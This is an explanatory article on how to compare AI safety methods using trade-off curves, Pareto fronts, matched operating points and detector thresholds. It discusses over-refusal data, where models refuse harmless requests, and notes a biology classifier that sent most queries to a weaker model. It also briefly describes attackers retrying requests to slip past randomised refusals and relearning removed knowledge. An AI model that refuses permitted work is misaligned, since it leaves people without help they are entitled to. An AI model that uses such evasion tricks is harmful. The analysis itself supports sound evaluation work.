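# Comparing AI safety methods by trade-off curves and at matched operating points

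## Safety scores, guardrail metrics and dominance

AI safety methods are techniques for making an AI system less likely to do harm. Some train a language model to decline dangerous requests. Others put a filter between the model and its users, or change the model's internal activity while it runs. Researchers compare these methods by running each one on the same test prompts and counting how often the system behaves well. But nearly every method has side effects. A model that declines more dangerous requests often declines more harmless ones too, or loses some of its ability. Researchers can also make most methods more or less strict, which changes both the benefit and the side effects. A fair comparison therefore has to account for each method's side effects and how strict it was set to be.

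### What a safety score leaves out

A safety metric is the number that a safety method should improve. A common one is the share of harmful requests that the system refuses. A program that refuses every request scores 100% on this metric. No working assistant can beat that score, so ranking systems by this metric alone puts a useless program at the top.

Real systems can move a long way towards behaving like that program. *SafeSearch* (2025) describes a way to train search agents (language models that look things up before answering) with rewards for both helpfulness and safety. The trained agent refused fewer than 15% of 300 prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless requests that look dangerous. A version trained without the helpfulness reward refused more than twice as often.

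A company can also deliberately choose a system close to the program that declines everything. Anthropic did this for biology when it launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier (a smaller AI system that watches for a given kind of content) that caught almost all biology queries and passed them to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company thought misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. The choice may have been sensible, but a safety score could not have shown how much less useful it made the model for biology.

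Researchers report a guardrail metric alongside the safety metric to show whether improving safety made something else worse. If the safety metric is the share of harmful requests refused, the guardrail metric can be the share of harmless requests answered. A program that declines everything scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second. The term is common in A/B testing, where a company tries out a product change on some of its users, and has little to do with "guardrails" in the sense of safety filters. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) distinguishes success metrics, which the change should improve, from guardrail metrics, which need only pass a non-inferiority test, meaning that the data rule out a deterioration larger than some margin. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives engineering students similar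 advice. He tells them to choose one primary metric before the experiment, along with a few secondary metrics that measure drawbacks, and to report the secondary results even when they are unflattering.

Several public test sets supply the harmless requests. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) lists XSTest and OKTest, whose prompts are safe but look risky, along with PHTest, OR-Bench and FalseReject. All of them count refusals, so a model could score 100 by answering every harmless request with vague filler. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) therefore has GPT-5.1 and human annotators grade responses to 200 harmless prompts for helpfulness and correctness, without knowing which method produced them. A response counts as "useful compliance" only if it avoids refusing and has some substance. Refusal counts can also be too harsh. *SafeSearch*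 mentions a reply that counted as a refusal under the OR-Bench rubric even though it offered the user safe alternatives and arguably helped. *Blind Refusal* (2026) objects that these test sets contain only plainly safe requests, so they miss refusals to help someone get around an unjust or absurd rule.

How closely safety and over-refusal (the refusal of harmless requests) are correlated across models is unsettled. *Blind Refusal* cites a rank correlation of 0.89 between safety score and over-refusal rate across 32 models. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 models with downloadable weights and found a correlation of −0.03 between over-refusal and harmful compliance, which is the rate at which a model produces unsafe content in response to a toxic prompt. The two results cover different models and use different measures. Part of the gap may arise because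 a model in the audit can respond to a toxic prompt safely without refusing it, and because several models have harmful compliance so near zero that little variation remains to correlate with over-refusal. Neither figure justifies comparing models by safety score alone, since a high score mostly picks out models that refuse a lot if the correlation is near 0.9, and the score gives almost no information about over-refusal if the correlation is near zero.

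### Methods, settings and operating points

A method is a technique, such as a particular classifier or way of training. Its setting is the quantity that researchers adjust to make it stricter or looser, such as the threshold above which a classifier blocks a message or the weight on a penalty during training. An operating point is the pair of values measured for the safety score and the guardrail metric at one setting. The operating points that a method reaches as its setting varies form its trade-off curve. A published pair of scores is one operating point, usually out of many that the method can reach.

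Even a single trained model can have quite different operating points. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results with and without the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company adds on claude.ai. The model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful requests without the prompt and 99.53% with it. Over-refusal also rose slightly, from none of the harmless requests to 0.34% of them, although the model's weights were the same.

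A new setting is easy to mistake for a better method. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced the Fable 5 biology classifier with a retrained one and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model. Loosening the old classifier would also have reduced fallbacks, but it would have let more dangerous queries through. Anthropic wrote that the new classifier was better at telling benign queries from dual-use ones (those with both peaceful and harmful applications) and still generally triggered on harmful content, which would mean the method improved. But the announcement does not give the rate of missed harmful queries before or after the change, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the 85% came from a better classifier and how much from a looser one.

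Three invented methods, A, B and C, illustrate the difference. Each has five settings, from loosest to strictest, and at each setting all three answer the same share of harmless requests.

| Setting | Harmless requests answered (%) | Harmful requests refused by A (%) | Harmful requests refused by B (%) | Harmful requests refused by C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (loosest) | 98 | 40 | 30 | 50 |
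| 2 | 95 | 60 | 50 | 62 |
| 3 | 90 | 75 | 66 | 70 |
| 4 | 80 | 85 | 78 | 76 |
| 5 (strictest) | 60 | 92 | 88 | 80 |

A at its second setting is the point (95, 60), with the guardrail value written first. Higher is better on both metrics. In practice, two methods' settings rarely give the same guardrail values. For example, one method's settings might give 97%, 91% and 70% answered, and another's 94% and 82%.

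### Dominance and the Pareto front

One operating point dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. Let g(p) be the guardrail value of a point p and s(p) its safety value. Then p dominates q, in symbols p ≻ q, when

g(p) ≥ g(q) and s(p) ≥ s(q), and at least one of the two inequalities is strict.

A at (80, 85) dominates B at (80, 78) because it answers just as many harmless requests and refuses more harmful ones. Someone who cares only about these two metrics has no reason to prefer B's point, whatever weight they put on each. Checking for dominance therefore doesn't require deciding how to weigh harmful requests let through against harmless ones turned away. But often each point is better on one metric, so neither dominates and the two are incomparable.

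How a dominance rule treats ties can affect which models it eliminates. Al Hasan and Biswas describe their best models as those for which no other model does better on both metrics at once. Under that rule, A at (80, 85) would not eliminate B at (80, 78), because both answer 80% and A does better only on the second metric.

Dominance extends from points to whole curves. Write P(A) for the set of A's operating points and P(B) for B's. Method A dominates method B when

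for every q in P(B) there is some p in P(A) such that p ≻ q.

B is then dominated, which means that for every setting of B, some setting of A does at least as well on both metrics and better on one. This is the case in the table, where A leads B by 10, 10, 9, 7 and 4 percentage points from the top row to the bottom.

A and C have no such relation. C refuses more harmful requests when both answer 98% of harmless ones (50 against 40) and still slightly more at 95% (62 against 60). At 90% A is ahead, 75 to 70, and its lead keeps growing as the settings get stricter. The curves cross somewhere between 95 and 90% answered, at about 93.6% if straight lines join the points. An operator who can afford to turn away only 5% of harmless requests should take C, and one who can afford 10% should take A. "Which is better?" has no answer here until someone says how much over-refusal they will put up with.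 (C does not dominate B either. B overtakes it at 80% answered.)

The Pareto front, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is the set of points in a collection that no other point in it dominates. For a collection P,

F(P) = {p in P : there is no q in P with q ≻ p}.

Of the fifteen points in the table, five are not dominated by any other: C's (98, 50) and (95, 62), and A's (90, 75), (80, 85) and (60, 92). All of B's points are dominated. Points from C dominate A's two loosest points, and points from A dominate C's remaining three.

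Real data look similar, if messier. Al Hasan and Biswas give these figures for five models on OR-Bench, where lower is better in both columns:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Unsafe responses to toxic prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26 | 29.71 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12 | 0.30 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70 | 11.70 |

Qwen and Falcon each dominate Llama and Airavata. Qwen, Falcon and DeepSeek are mutually incomparable and form the front. Airavata shows that frequent refusals don't guarantee safety, since it refused two in five harmless prompts and still produced unsafe content for more than a tenth of the toxic ones. Qwen's dominance over Llama is less certain. Its lead on refusals is huge, but its lead on unsafe responses is only 0.14 percentage points, and the two AI judges in the audit disagreed substantially about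 what was unsafe. Each model also appears at a single operating point, so the front compares the five systems as configured for one test, not the training methods behind them.

### Why two points leave the ranking open

Suppose one paper reports B at (80, 78) and another reports A at (95, 60). B's safety score is 18 percentage points higher, but A answers 15 points more of the harmless requests, so neither point dominates the other. A can also be set to (80, 85), where it matches B on harmless requests and its safety score is 7 points higher. B is the worse method throughout, but the published points compare a strict setting of B with a loose setting of A. From those points, a reader who looks only at safety scores will choose B, and a more careful reader will wrongly conclude that the two methods strike different balances and that the choice is a matter of taste.

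That pair is not unusual. With five settings each, A and B form 25 pairs of points, and A's point dominates only in the five pairs that share a row. The other 20 pairs are incomparable, and in ten of those B has the higher safety score. So even if one method is better in every row, a comparison usually won't show dominance when two research groups choose their settings independently, and it is even less reliable when an author chooses a flattering setting.

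The reader couldn't infer the opposite from the two published points either. They are equally consistent with a different B that refuses 65% of harmful requests while answering 95% of harmless ones, and that B would beat A at the 95% answer rate. When two points are incomparable, A may dominate B, B may dominate A, or the curves may cross. A clear win between single points can also mislead. C at (95, 62) dominates A at (95, 60), but A at (90, 75) dominates C at (90, 70), so neither comparison settles which method is better.

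One way to rank methods is to combine each pair of rates into a single number. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) acknowledges that refusal rates on harmful and benign requests move in opposite directions and are not directly comparable across methods, and then uses the F1 score. This is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of refused requests that were harmful) and recall (the share of harmful requests refused). F1 always produces a ranking, but only of points. On a test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, B at (80, 78) refuses 78 of the harmful ones, misses 22 and wrongly refuses 20 harmless ones, so its F1 is 2 × 78 / (2 × 78 + 22 + 20), or 0.79. A at (95, 60) gets 0.73, so the dominated method, B, ranks first. With 900 harmless requests in the test instead of 100, B's score falls to 0.44 and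 A's to 0.59, which reverses the ranking although neither method has changed.

Published model comparisons also depend on the setting. In Anthropic's figures, neither Fable 5.1 nor an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, dominates the other when both run without a system prompt. Opus 5 responded harmlessly to more of the harmful requests (96.34% against 94.67%), but it refused 0.09% of the harmless ones, while Fable 5.1 refused none. With the claude.ai system prompts, Fable 5.1 did better on both harmful requests (99.53% against 98.54%) and over-refusal (0.34% against 0.47%), although the error margins on over-refusal just overlap.

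One remedy is to compare whole trade-off curves by running each method at many settings and checking whether one curve stays ahead or where the curves cross. Some comparisons also use hypervolume, the area that a curve dominates. Krishnamachari recommends plotting the curves partly to address the suspicion that authors picked a convenient operating point. The other remedy is a matched comparison, which sets every method to the same value of the guardrail metric and then compares them on safety. Each row of the invented table is a matched comparison. When 90% of harmless requests are answered, the order is A, C, B, and at 95% it is C, A, B.

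## Tracing a trade-off curve by sweeping a setting

Sweeping a setting means running one method at a series of values of that setting. The number of operating points researchers can practically measure for a trade-off curve depends on how much work it takes to change the setting. Some settings take no extra work to change after the first measurement, while others require training a new model for every value.

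### What each new point costs

A detector's threshold is the setting that takes the least compute to sweep, because the detector, such as a classifier for harmful requests, has to score each test message only once. Researchers can then plot the whole curve by using those scores to count how many harmful and harmless messages each threshold would block.

When the detector filters training data, each threshold requires training a new model because it produces a different training set. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained language models on text from which a classifier had removed medical content, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Each point on their curves required a full training run of a model with 521 million parameters. They removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), and compared dropping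 whole documents with dropping only the medical tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering consistently did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology, which they wanted to keep. A document filter that removes a stray medical passage also removes the harmless text around it.

Steering adds a fixed direction, such as one associated with refusal, to a model's internal activity while it runs, and a coefficient controls how strongly. Changing the coefficient requires no retraining, but it changes the model's answers, so the model must go through the whole test set again for each value. The same is true of mixing a model's weights from before safety training, w₀, with its weights from afterwards, w₁. For any α from 0 to 1, (1 − α)w₀ + αw₁ is a model part of the way between them, and α is also useful for calibrating methods to equal capability. *Modular Pretraining Enables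 Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes another such setting. Its method, GRAM, confines a hazardous subject such as virology to a removable module in the network. Scaling a module's contribution from zero to one at run time restored the capability to its normal level and left the model's core performance unchanged.

Sweeping a loss weight takes much more compute than sweeping a setting that can be changed after training. Many training methods minimise a sum such as L₁ + λL₂, where L₁ measures errors on ordinary tasks, L₂ measures unsafe behaviour and the loss weight λ sets the balance between them. Since λ affects the model from the first step of training, each new value needs its own run. GRAM also has a training-time setting, which is the probability that text on a hazardous subject updates the rest of the network as well as the removable module. Raising this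 probability makes the model better at the subject but spreads the knowledge outside the module.

Researchers can save money by evaluating checkpoints, the copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Evaluating twenty checkpoints gives twenty points from a single training run. But training time is not really a strictness setting, because a model changes in many ways as it trains, and the path through the checkpoints can double back on itself.

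### Reward against KL divergence

Preference training supplied some early examples of swept curves. It trains a language model to give answers that people prefer, usually as predicted by a reward model, a second AI system that scores answers. A language model that moves too far from its starting point can end up producing bad answers that the reward model happens to score well. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty:

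maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)].

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, and both averages are taken over answers that π generates. The KL divergence is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as π favours answers that π₀ would rarely give. In these studies, reward replaces the safety metric, KL divergence is the guardrail metric (lower is better), and the setting is usually the loss weight β.

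*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The paper's test on a sentiment task used 22 training runs, most of them with different settings for how strongly to keep the model close to its starting point, and measured reward and KL divergence every 100 training steps. DPO's curve dominated that of PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this kind of training, and was still better when PPO trained on the true reward. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compares later variants of DPO in the same way.

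A more recent example shows how the choice of axis can affect a comparison. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, swept β for their method, DAR, and for competing methods on three datasets, and DAR reached higher rewards at lower KL divergence. But DAR penalises a weighted mixture of two distances, one from the starting model and one from the model's most recent version, and the plot uses that mixture as DAR's KL divergence. A model in training is usually close to its most recent version, so the mixture tends to be smaller than the distance from the starting model. Suppose a model's distance is 10 from the starting model and 1 from its most recent version. With a weight of 0.1 on the first distance, which He and colleagues used when testing DAR's sensitivity to β, DAR would be plotted at 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, while a competing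 method that had moved equally far from the starting model would be plotted at 10. Some of DAR's lead may therefore come from the choice of axis. DAR also won more often than the other methods when GPT-4-Turbo judged its answers against the starting model's (92.4% on average, against 85.2% for the next best), but those win rates don't compare the methods at equal KL divergence.

A sweep over β also holds every other training choice fixed, and a bad choice can lower the whole curve. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the KL penalty for PPO and for a new algorithm, KLQ, and found very similar curves. But the other settings came from earlier tuning of PPO, so KLQ might do better with its own tuning. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports large sweeps over the training choices of three algorithms, and its main figure shows the runs with the highest reward gains.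 Choosing runs this way is fair if each algorithm gets a similar amount of searching.

### Joining the measured points

A sweep leaves gaps. Method A in the invented table has points at 90% and 80% of harmless requests answered, and an operator may want to know what it can do at 85%. The most cautious answer relies only on settings that someone has measured. If the operator needs at least t% of harmless requests answered, the best safety value that A is known to reach is

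S(t) = max { s(p) : p in P(A), g(p) ≥ t }.

At t = 85, the eligible points are (98, 40), (95, 60) and (90, 75), and the best of them has a 75% refusal rate on harmful requests. A plot of S against t looks like a staircase, flat between measured points with a jump at each one. S requires no assumptions about the settings in between.

A straight line between A's two points gives 80% at t = 85. This is justified if the system can pick one of the two settings at random for each request and both metrics are averages over requests. Say it uses the looser setting with probability q and the stricter one otherwise. The expected values are then

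g = 90q + 80(1 − q) and s = 75q + 85(1 − q),

which for q = 1/2 gives exactly (85, 80). Other values of q give the rest of the line.

Randomising between two settings can improve on a measured point. If A's third setting had answered 90% of harmless requests but refused only 65% of harmful ones, the operator could instead have used the second setting two-thirds of the time and the fourth one-third of the time, which would also answer 90% but refuse 68.3%. The two settings can also belong to different methods. The straight-line curves of A and C cross at about 93.6% answered, where each refuses 64.3% of harmful requests. Randomising between C at (95, 62) and A at (90, 75) refuses 65.7% at the same answer rate, so a mixture of the two methods is better than either near the crossing.

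This calculation fails when an attacker can retry. Suppose A's stricter setting refuses everything its looser setting refuses, plus another 10% of the harmful requests. With a fair coin toss, each request in that extra 10% has a 50% chance of getting through on each attempt, and a 97% chance of getting through at least once in five attempts. With enough retries, the system refuses only 75% of harmful requests. Harmless users who give up after one refusal still get answers only 85% of the time, so the operator ends up near (85, 75) and would do better using the looser setting for everyone. Tossing the coin once per account helps, but an attacker can get around this by opening more accounts.

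Some researchers draw smooth curves instead. He and colleagues fit a parabola to each method's points and mark DAR's peak reward at the top of the fitted curve, which may not match any model they trained. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* uses Gaussian smoothing, a kind of moving average, and attributes most of the remaining differences between its curves to noise. Smoothing can make noisy data easier to read, but the height of the curve between points depends partly on the fit, and a parabola always has a single peak, whatever the shape of the data.

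### Training runs as paths

Researchers were already using checkpoint curves to study unlearning, which means making a trained model lose particular knowledge. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) taught two language models facts about 200 invented authors, then tried four methods of making them forget 2, 10 or 20 of those authors. After each epoch (a pass through the material to forget), they plotted the model's forget quality against its general usefulness. An ideal method would move the model straight up, gaining forget quality without losing usefulness.

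None of the four methods succeeded. With only two authors to forget, the paths were almost vertical but never got high enough for the model to pass as one that had never seen those authors. With more authors, some paths reached high forget quality, but usefulness fell sharply and some models began to write gibberish. Two methods that also trained on the material to keep followed a zig-zag path, first gaining forget quality and losing usefulness, then partly reversing both changes. More training did not mean stricter forgetting for these methods, so there was no particular reason to use their last checkpoints to represent them.

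Preference training can produce a similar shape. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) traces reward and KL divergence during training, and the standard method's path ends in a hook because its KL divergence rose too far and then fell as training settled. The same run could therefore have two different rewards at one KL value, and a rule that stops training at a target KL value could stop it too early.

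Randomising between models would not justify drawing straight lines between TOFU's points, because neither axis is a simple average. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the model with one that never saw the forgotten authors. Usefulness is the harmonic mean of nine scores, which is low if any one of them is low. With just two scores, for example, a model that scores 0.9 and 0.1 has a harmonic mean of 0.18, as does one that scores 0.1 and 0.9. Switching between them at random, with equal probability, gives 0.5 on both scores and a harmonic mean of 0.5, far above the 0.18 on the straight line.

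### Selective Gradient Masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) used checkpoint curves to compare ways of keeping a hazardous subject out of a language model. It measured loss, a model's average error in predicting test text. The safety metric is forget loss, the loss on the hazardous subject, where higher is better. The guardrail metric is retain loss, the loss on other subjects, where lower is better.

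Filtering the subject out of the training data is imperfect, because classifiers miss some of it and a page on another topic may contain a relevant paragraph. Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) is an attempt to tolerate such errors. It reserves a small part of the network for the hazardous subject. In the larger experiment, this part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer. When the model trains on text labelled as hazardous, the training program computes the gradient, which is the adjustment to each weight that would reduce the prediction error. It then sets the adjustments to all unreserved weights to zero, so that only the reserved part learns from the text. On text confidently labelled as harmless, the program switches the reserved part off, which trains the rest of the network to work without it. All remaining text trains the whole network normally. After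 training, the developer removes the knowledge in the reserved weights by setting them to zero.

Mislabelled text trains the whole network, yet much of what the model learns from it still ends up in the reserved part. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled hazardous text changed the reserved weights much more than unlabelled harmless text did. Their explanation is that the model already relies on the reserved part for the hazardous subject, so further learning about that subject goes there too.

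The first test of SGTM used a model with 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. When 1% of the Spanish text was left unlabelled, SGTM had a higher forget loss at any fixed retain loss than a filter that missed the same 1%, and it came close to a perfect filter. It learned English more slowly, finishing with about the same retain loss as the imperfect filter had after 80% of training. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM learned about as much Spanish from 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would from 965,000.

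In the larger experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia. They aimed to remove knowledge of biology, which made up about 3.7% of the text, using labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, which makes some errors. They compared SGTM with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict filter that also removed medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. For each method, they plotted forget loss against retain loss at checkpoints spaced evenly through training. SGTM had a higher forget loss than either filter at any given retain loss, whether retain loss was measured on general knowledge (culture, geography, history and society) or on the biology-adjacent subjects that the strict filter removed. The result was the same when they repeated the experiment with military topics instead of biology.

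#### Ruling out a model that is worse at everything

A model that predicts all text badly also has a high forget loss. SGTM's final model predicted general text worse than either filtered model, so its high forget loss could have come from that. The curves make it possible to check this by comparing the methods at equal retain loss. Each filter's training run passes through a checkpoint that predicts general text only as well as SGTM's final model does, and even that checkpoint has a lower forget loss on biology.

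Gradient Routing, the earlier method that SGTM modifies, does worse in the same comparison. At the end of training, its forget and retain losses were both about the same as the weak filter's after 20% of training. Its forget loss was therefore higher than that of the finished weak-filter model, but its curve was similar to the weak filter's, so it had mostly just learned less of everything.

Shilov and colleagues used the same matching to test how easily an attacker could restore a model's biology knowledge by training it on biology. The SGTM and strict-filter models needed 350 training steps to reach an unfiltered model's level of biology knowledge, the weak-filter model needed 325, and a model treated with an unlearning method called RMU needed only 50. When they restarted the weak-filter test from a checkpoint with the same general retain loss as SGTM's final model, the weak-filter model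 took about as many steps as SGTM. SGTM's small lead over the weak filter therefore seems to come from SGTM being a slightly weaker model, which would not explain its large lead over RMU.

Checkpoints are imperfect stand-ins for finished models. These runs used a schedule that lowers the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) during training, and models usually improve as it falls. If the rate falls to zero, as is common, it is already below 5% of its peak at the checkpoint used for the relearning test, so that comparison should be fairly reliable. At 20% of training, the rate is still above 90% of its peak, and a weak-filter run planned to end there might have finished at a different point. Rathi and Radford avoid this problem in their scaling plots, where each point is a separate, fully trained model of a different size, but that requires many more training runs.

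#### The compute penalty

Differences in loss are hard to interpret, so Shilov and colleagues converted them into training compute. They trained unfiltered models of four sizes and fitted the curve loss = aC^(−b), where C is compute. They then used the curve to estimate how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match each method's final loss. The compute penalty is the percentage by which that amount falls short of the full training budget. A negative penalty means the method reached a lower loss than the unfiltered model.

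| Method | Penalty on biology (%) | Penalty on biology-adjacent subjects (%) | Penalty on general knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| SGTM | 99 | 38 | 5 |

A high penalty is desirable in the first column and undesirable in the other two. Filtering improves general knowledge because all the methods trained for the same number of steps, and the filtered runs spent more of those steps on general text.

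Shilov and colleagues give SGTM's general-knowledge penalty as 5% where they present the results, but as 6% in their introduction and at the end of the appendix on compute, without explaining the difference. They also describe the 6% as the computational cost of the masking operations, although they calculate it from the final loss, not from how long masking takes. A developer choosing between SGTM and filtering should expect a larger gap, because both figures compare SGTM with the unfiltered model. Going by the table, SGTM's general knowledge is equivalent to 95% of the baseline compute and the weak filter's to 110%, which puts SGTM about 14% behind the weak filter. It is about 17% behind the strict one.

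These final figures alone do not show which method is better, because SGTM removes more biology knowledge than each filter but keeps less general knowledge. SGTM comes out ahead only when the methods are compared along their checkpoint curves.

#### A different guardrail, a different ranking

Which filter has the better trade-off depends on the guardrail metric. On general knowledge, it is the strict filter, which removes more of the biology scattered through neighbouring subjects. Its final model beats the weak filter's in both the first and last columns of the table. On the biology-adjacent subjects, the weak filter does better because the strict filter removes the articles that teach medicine and chemistry. A developer building a travel assistant could reasonably choose the strict filter, while one building a tool for hospitals would want the weak one. Averaging the retain loss over all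 the subjects to keep could have hidden this difference. SGTM's curve was better than both filters' under either guardrail, which is more convincing evidence for SGTM than a better result on general knowledge alone.

The SGTM models were very small, and Shilov and colleagues measured only loss, not whether a model could help with a dangerous task. Roland and colleagues also used loss to test GRAM, a related method, on models with up to 5 billion parameters. With complete labels, GRAM came close to data filtering at every size. In a test with smaller models, they then removed half the labels. The filtered models had as much knowledge of the subjects to be removed as an ordinary model trained with 85% of the compute, compared with 60% for GRAM. This comparison uses one operating point per method, and GRAM's core performance was competitive with filtering's but not matched to it. Roland and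 colleagues conclude that no method dominates once training cost, memory and resistance to retraining also count.

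## Comparing detectors at an equal false-positive rate

A detector scores each item, such as a message, an image or a model's answer, and flags the item if its score reaches a threshold. Some detectors are separate classifiers, while others are probes, small classifiers that read the internal activity of the model they protect. Researchers who have the scores can easily compare detectors at the same false-positive rate.

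### The ROC curve

Let s(x) be the score of item x and t the threshold. The two rates are

TPR(t) = share of harmful items with s(x) ≥ t, and FPR(t) = share of harmless items with s(x) ≥ t.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate (TPR) against the false-positive rate (FPR) as the threshold falls. It starts where the detector flags nothing and ends where it flags everything. It is a trade-off curve in which the TPR is the safety metric and the FPR, for which lower is better, is the guardrail metric.

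The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 when every harmful item scores higher than every harmless one, and about 0.5 when scores are random. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score doesn't change it.

### What F1 and the total area hide

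Suppose two invented detectors, D and E, score the same ten messages.

| Detector | Scores of the harmful messages | Scores of the harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.48, 0.44, 0.40, 0.36, 0.20 | 0.24, 0.16, 0.12, 0.08, 0.04 |
| E | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.85, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 |

D is better than E at telling harmful messages from harmless ones, but it has a lower F1 at the common default threshold of 0.5. D flags nothing at that threshold, so its F1 is 0. E flags four harmful messages and one harmless one, so its F1 is 2 × 4 / (2 × 4 + 1 + 1), or 0.8. Of the 25 possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless message, D gives the harmful message the higher score in 24 and E does so in 20, so their AUROCs are 0.96 and 0.80. If neither detector may flag a harmless message, D can catch four harmful ones and E only one. If each may flag one harmless message, D catches all five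 harmful ones and E catches four. D's F1 is 0 at the default threshold only because its scores are low, and lowering the threshold to 0.3 fixes this.

F1 can also make a useless detector look good. *ArtifactBench* (Oh, 2026) compared four detectors of AI-generated music. One, CLAM, had an AUROC of 0.284, so it usually gave human-made tracks higher scores than AI-generated ones. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 88.9% of the AI tracks and 94.2% of the human ones. Because about three-quarters of the tracks were AI-generated, these rates give an F1 of about 0.81, while flagging every track would give 0.86.

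AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but it averages over false-positive rates that no operator would accept. Here are two more invented detectors, J and K:

| Harmless items flagged (%) | Harmful items caught by J (%) | Harmful items caught by K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 10 |
| 10 | 64 | 80 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

With straight lines between the points, the area under the curve is 0.80 for J and 0.85 for K. But a service that receives a million harmless messages a day and has staff to review 10,000 false alarms needs a false-positive rate of no more than 1%. At that rate, J catches six times as many harmful messages as K. This difference barely affects the area because false-positive rates from 0 to 1% take up only a hundredth of the horizontal axis and contribute at most 0.01 to the total.

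### Setting the threshold before the test

A comparison that reflects deployment has five steps:

1. Split the labelled items into calibration data and test data, with no item or near-copy in both, and keep both out of the detectors' training data.
2. Choose a target false-positive rate that the deployment can tolerate.
3. For each detector, find the lowest threshold that keeps the share of harmless calibration items flagged within the target. With 1,000 harmless items and a target of 1%, the detector may flag ten.
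4. Freeze the thresholds.
5. Run the detectors on the test data and report both the false-positive rate and the true-positive rate that each one actually reaches.

Oh followed this procedure with a target of at most 5%, using 166 tracks for calibration and keeping 579 for a final test.

| Detector | Human-made tracks flagged (%) | AI-generated tracks caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ArtifactNet | 2.9 | 86.5 |
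| Deezer | 7.2 | 62.4 |
| SpecTTTra | 3.6 | 8.7 |
| CLAM | 0 | 0 |

CLAM detected nothing because the only threshold that met the target false-positive rate was above its highest possible score. Deezer missed the target, but ArtifactNet had both a lower false-positive rate and a higher detection rate, so it still ranks above Deezer. Deezer's 7.2% false-positive rate depends on the mix of human music in the test. Deezer flagged 2.0% of tracks from a public archive and 21.1% of a set of difficult examples from the web.

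Small calibration sets make it hard to achieve the target false-positive rate. Oh had 45 human-made tracks for calibration, so a limit of 5% allowed two false alarms. Lower targets need much more data. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) points out that 150 normal images cannot guarantee a false-positive rate of 1% with 95% confidence. Even with the threshold at the highest of n harmless scores, the true false-positive rate will exceed 1% if all n items happen to come from the lower-scoring 99% of harmless items. The probability of this is 0.99ⁿ, which is 22% for n = 150 and doesn't fall below 5% until n = 299.

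Researchers can instead choose each threshold on the test data, so that every detector has exactly the same false-positive rate there. The comparison then measures only how well each detector ranks messages, not how accurately its threshold was set. But it overstates real-world performance, since an operator can't use the labels of future messages to set a threshold. The overstatement may be small if the test set is large and resembles the calibration data. If the data have changed, matching on the test set hides that the detector would miss its target false-positive rate in use.

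### Actual and minimum cost in speaker recognition

Speaker recognition has an established way of reporting both kinds of result. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run evaluations since 1996 in which systems decide whether a particular person is speaking in a recording. In its *2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation Plan*, NIST (2024) asks each system to output a log-likelihood ratio. This is the logarithm of how many times more probable the recording is if the target person is speaking than if someone else is. The normalised detection cost at a threshold θ is

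C(θ) = P_miss(θ) + β · P_fa(θ), where β = (C_fa / C_miss) × (1 − π) / π.

P_miss is the share of the target's recordings that the system misses, and P_fa is the false-positive rate. C_miss and C_fa are the costs of a miss and a false positive, and π is the assumed probability that the target is speaking. With equal costs and π = 0.01, β is 99, so a false-positive rate of 1% adds as much to the cost as a miss rate of 99%.

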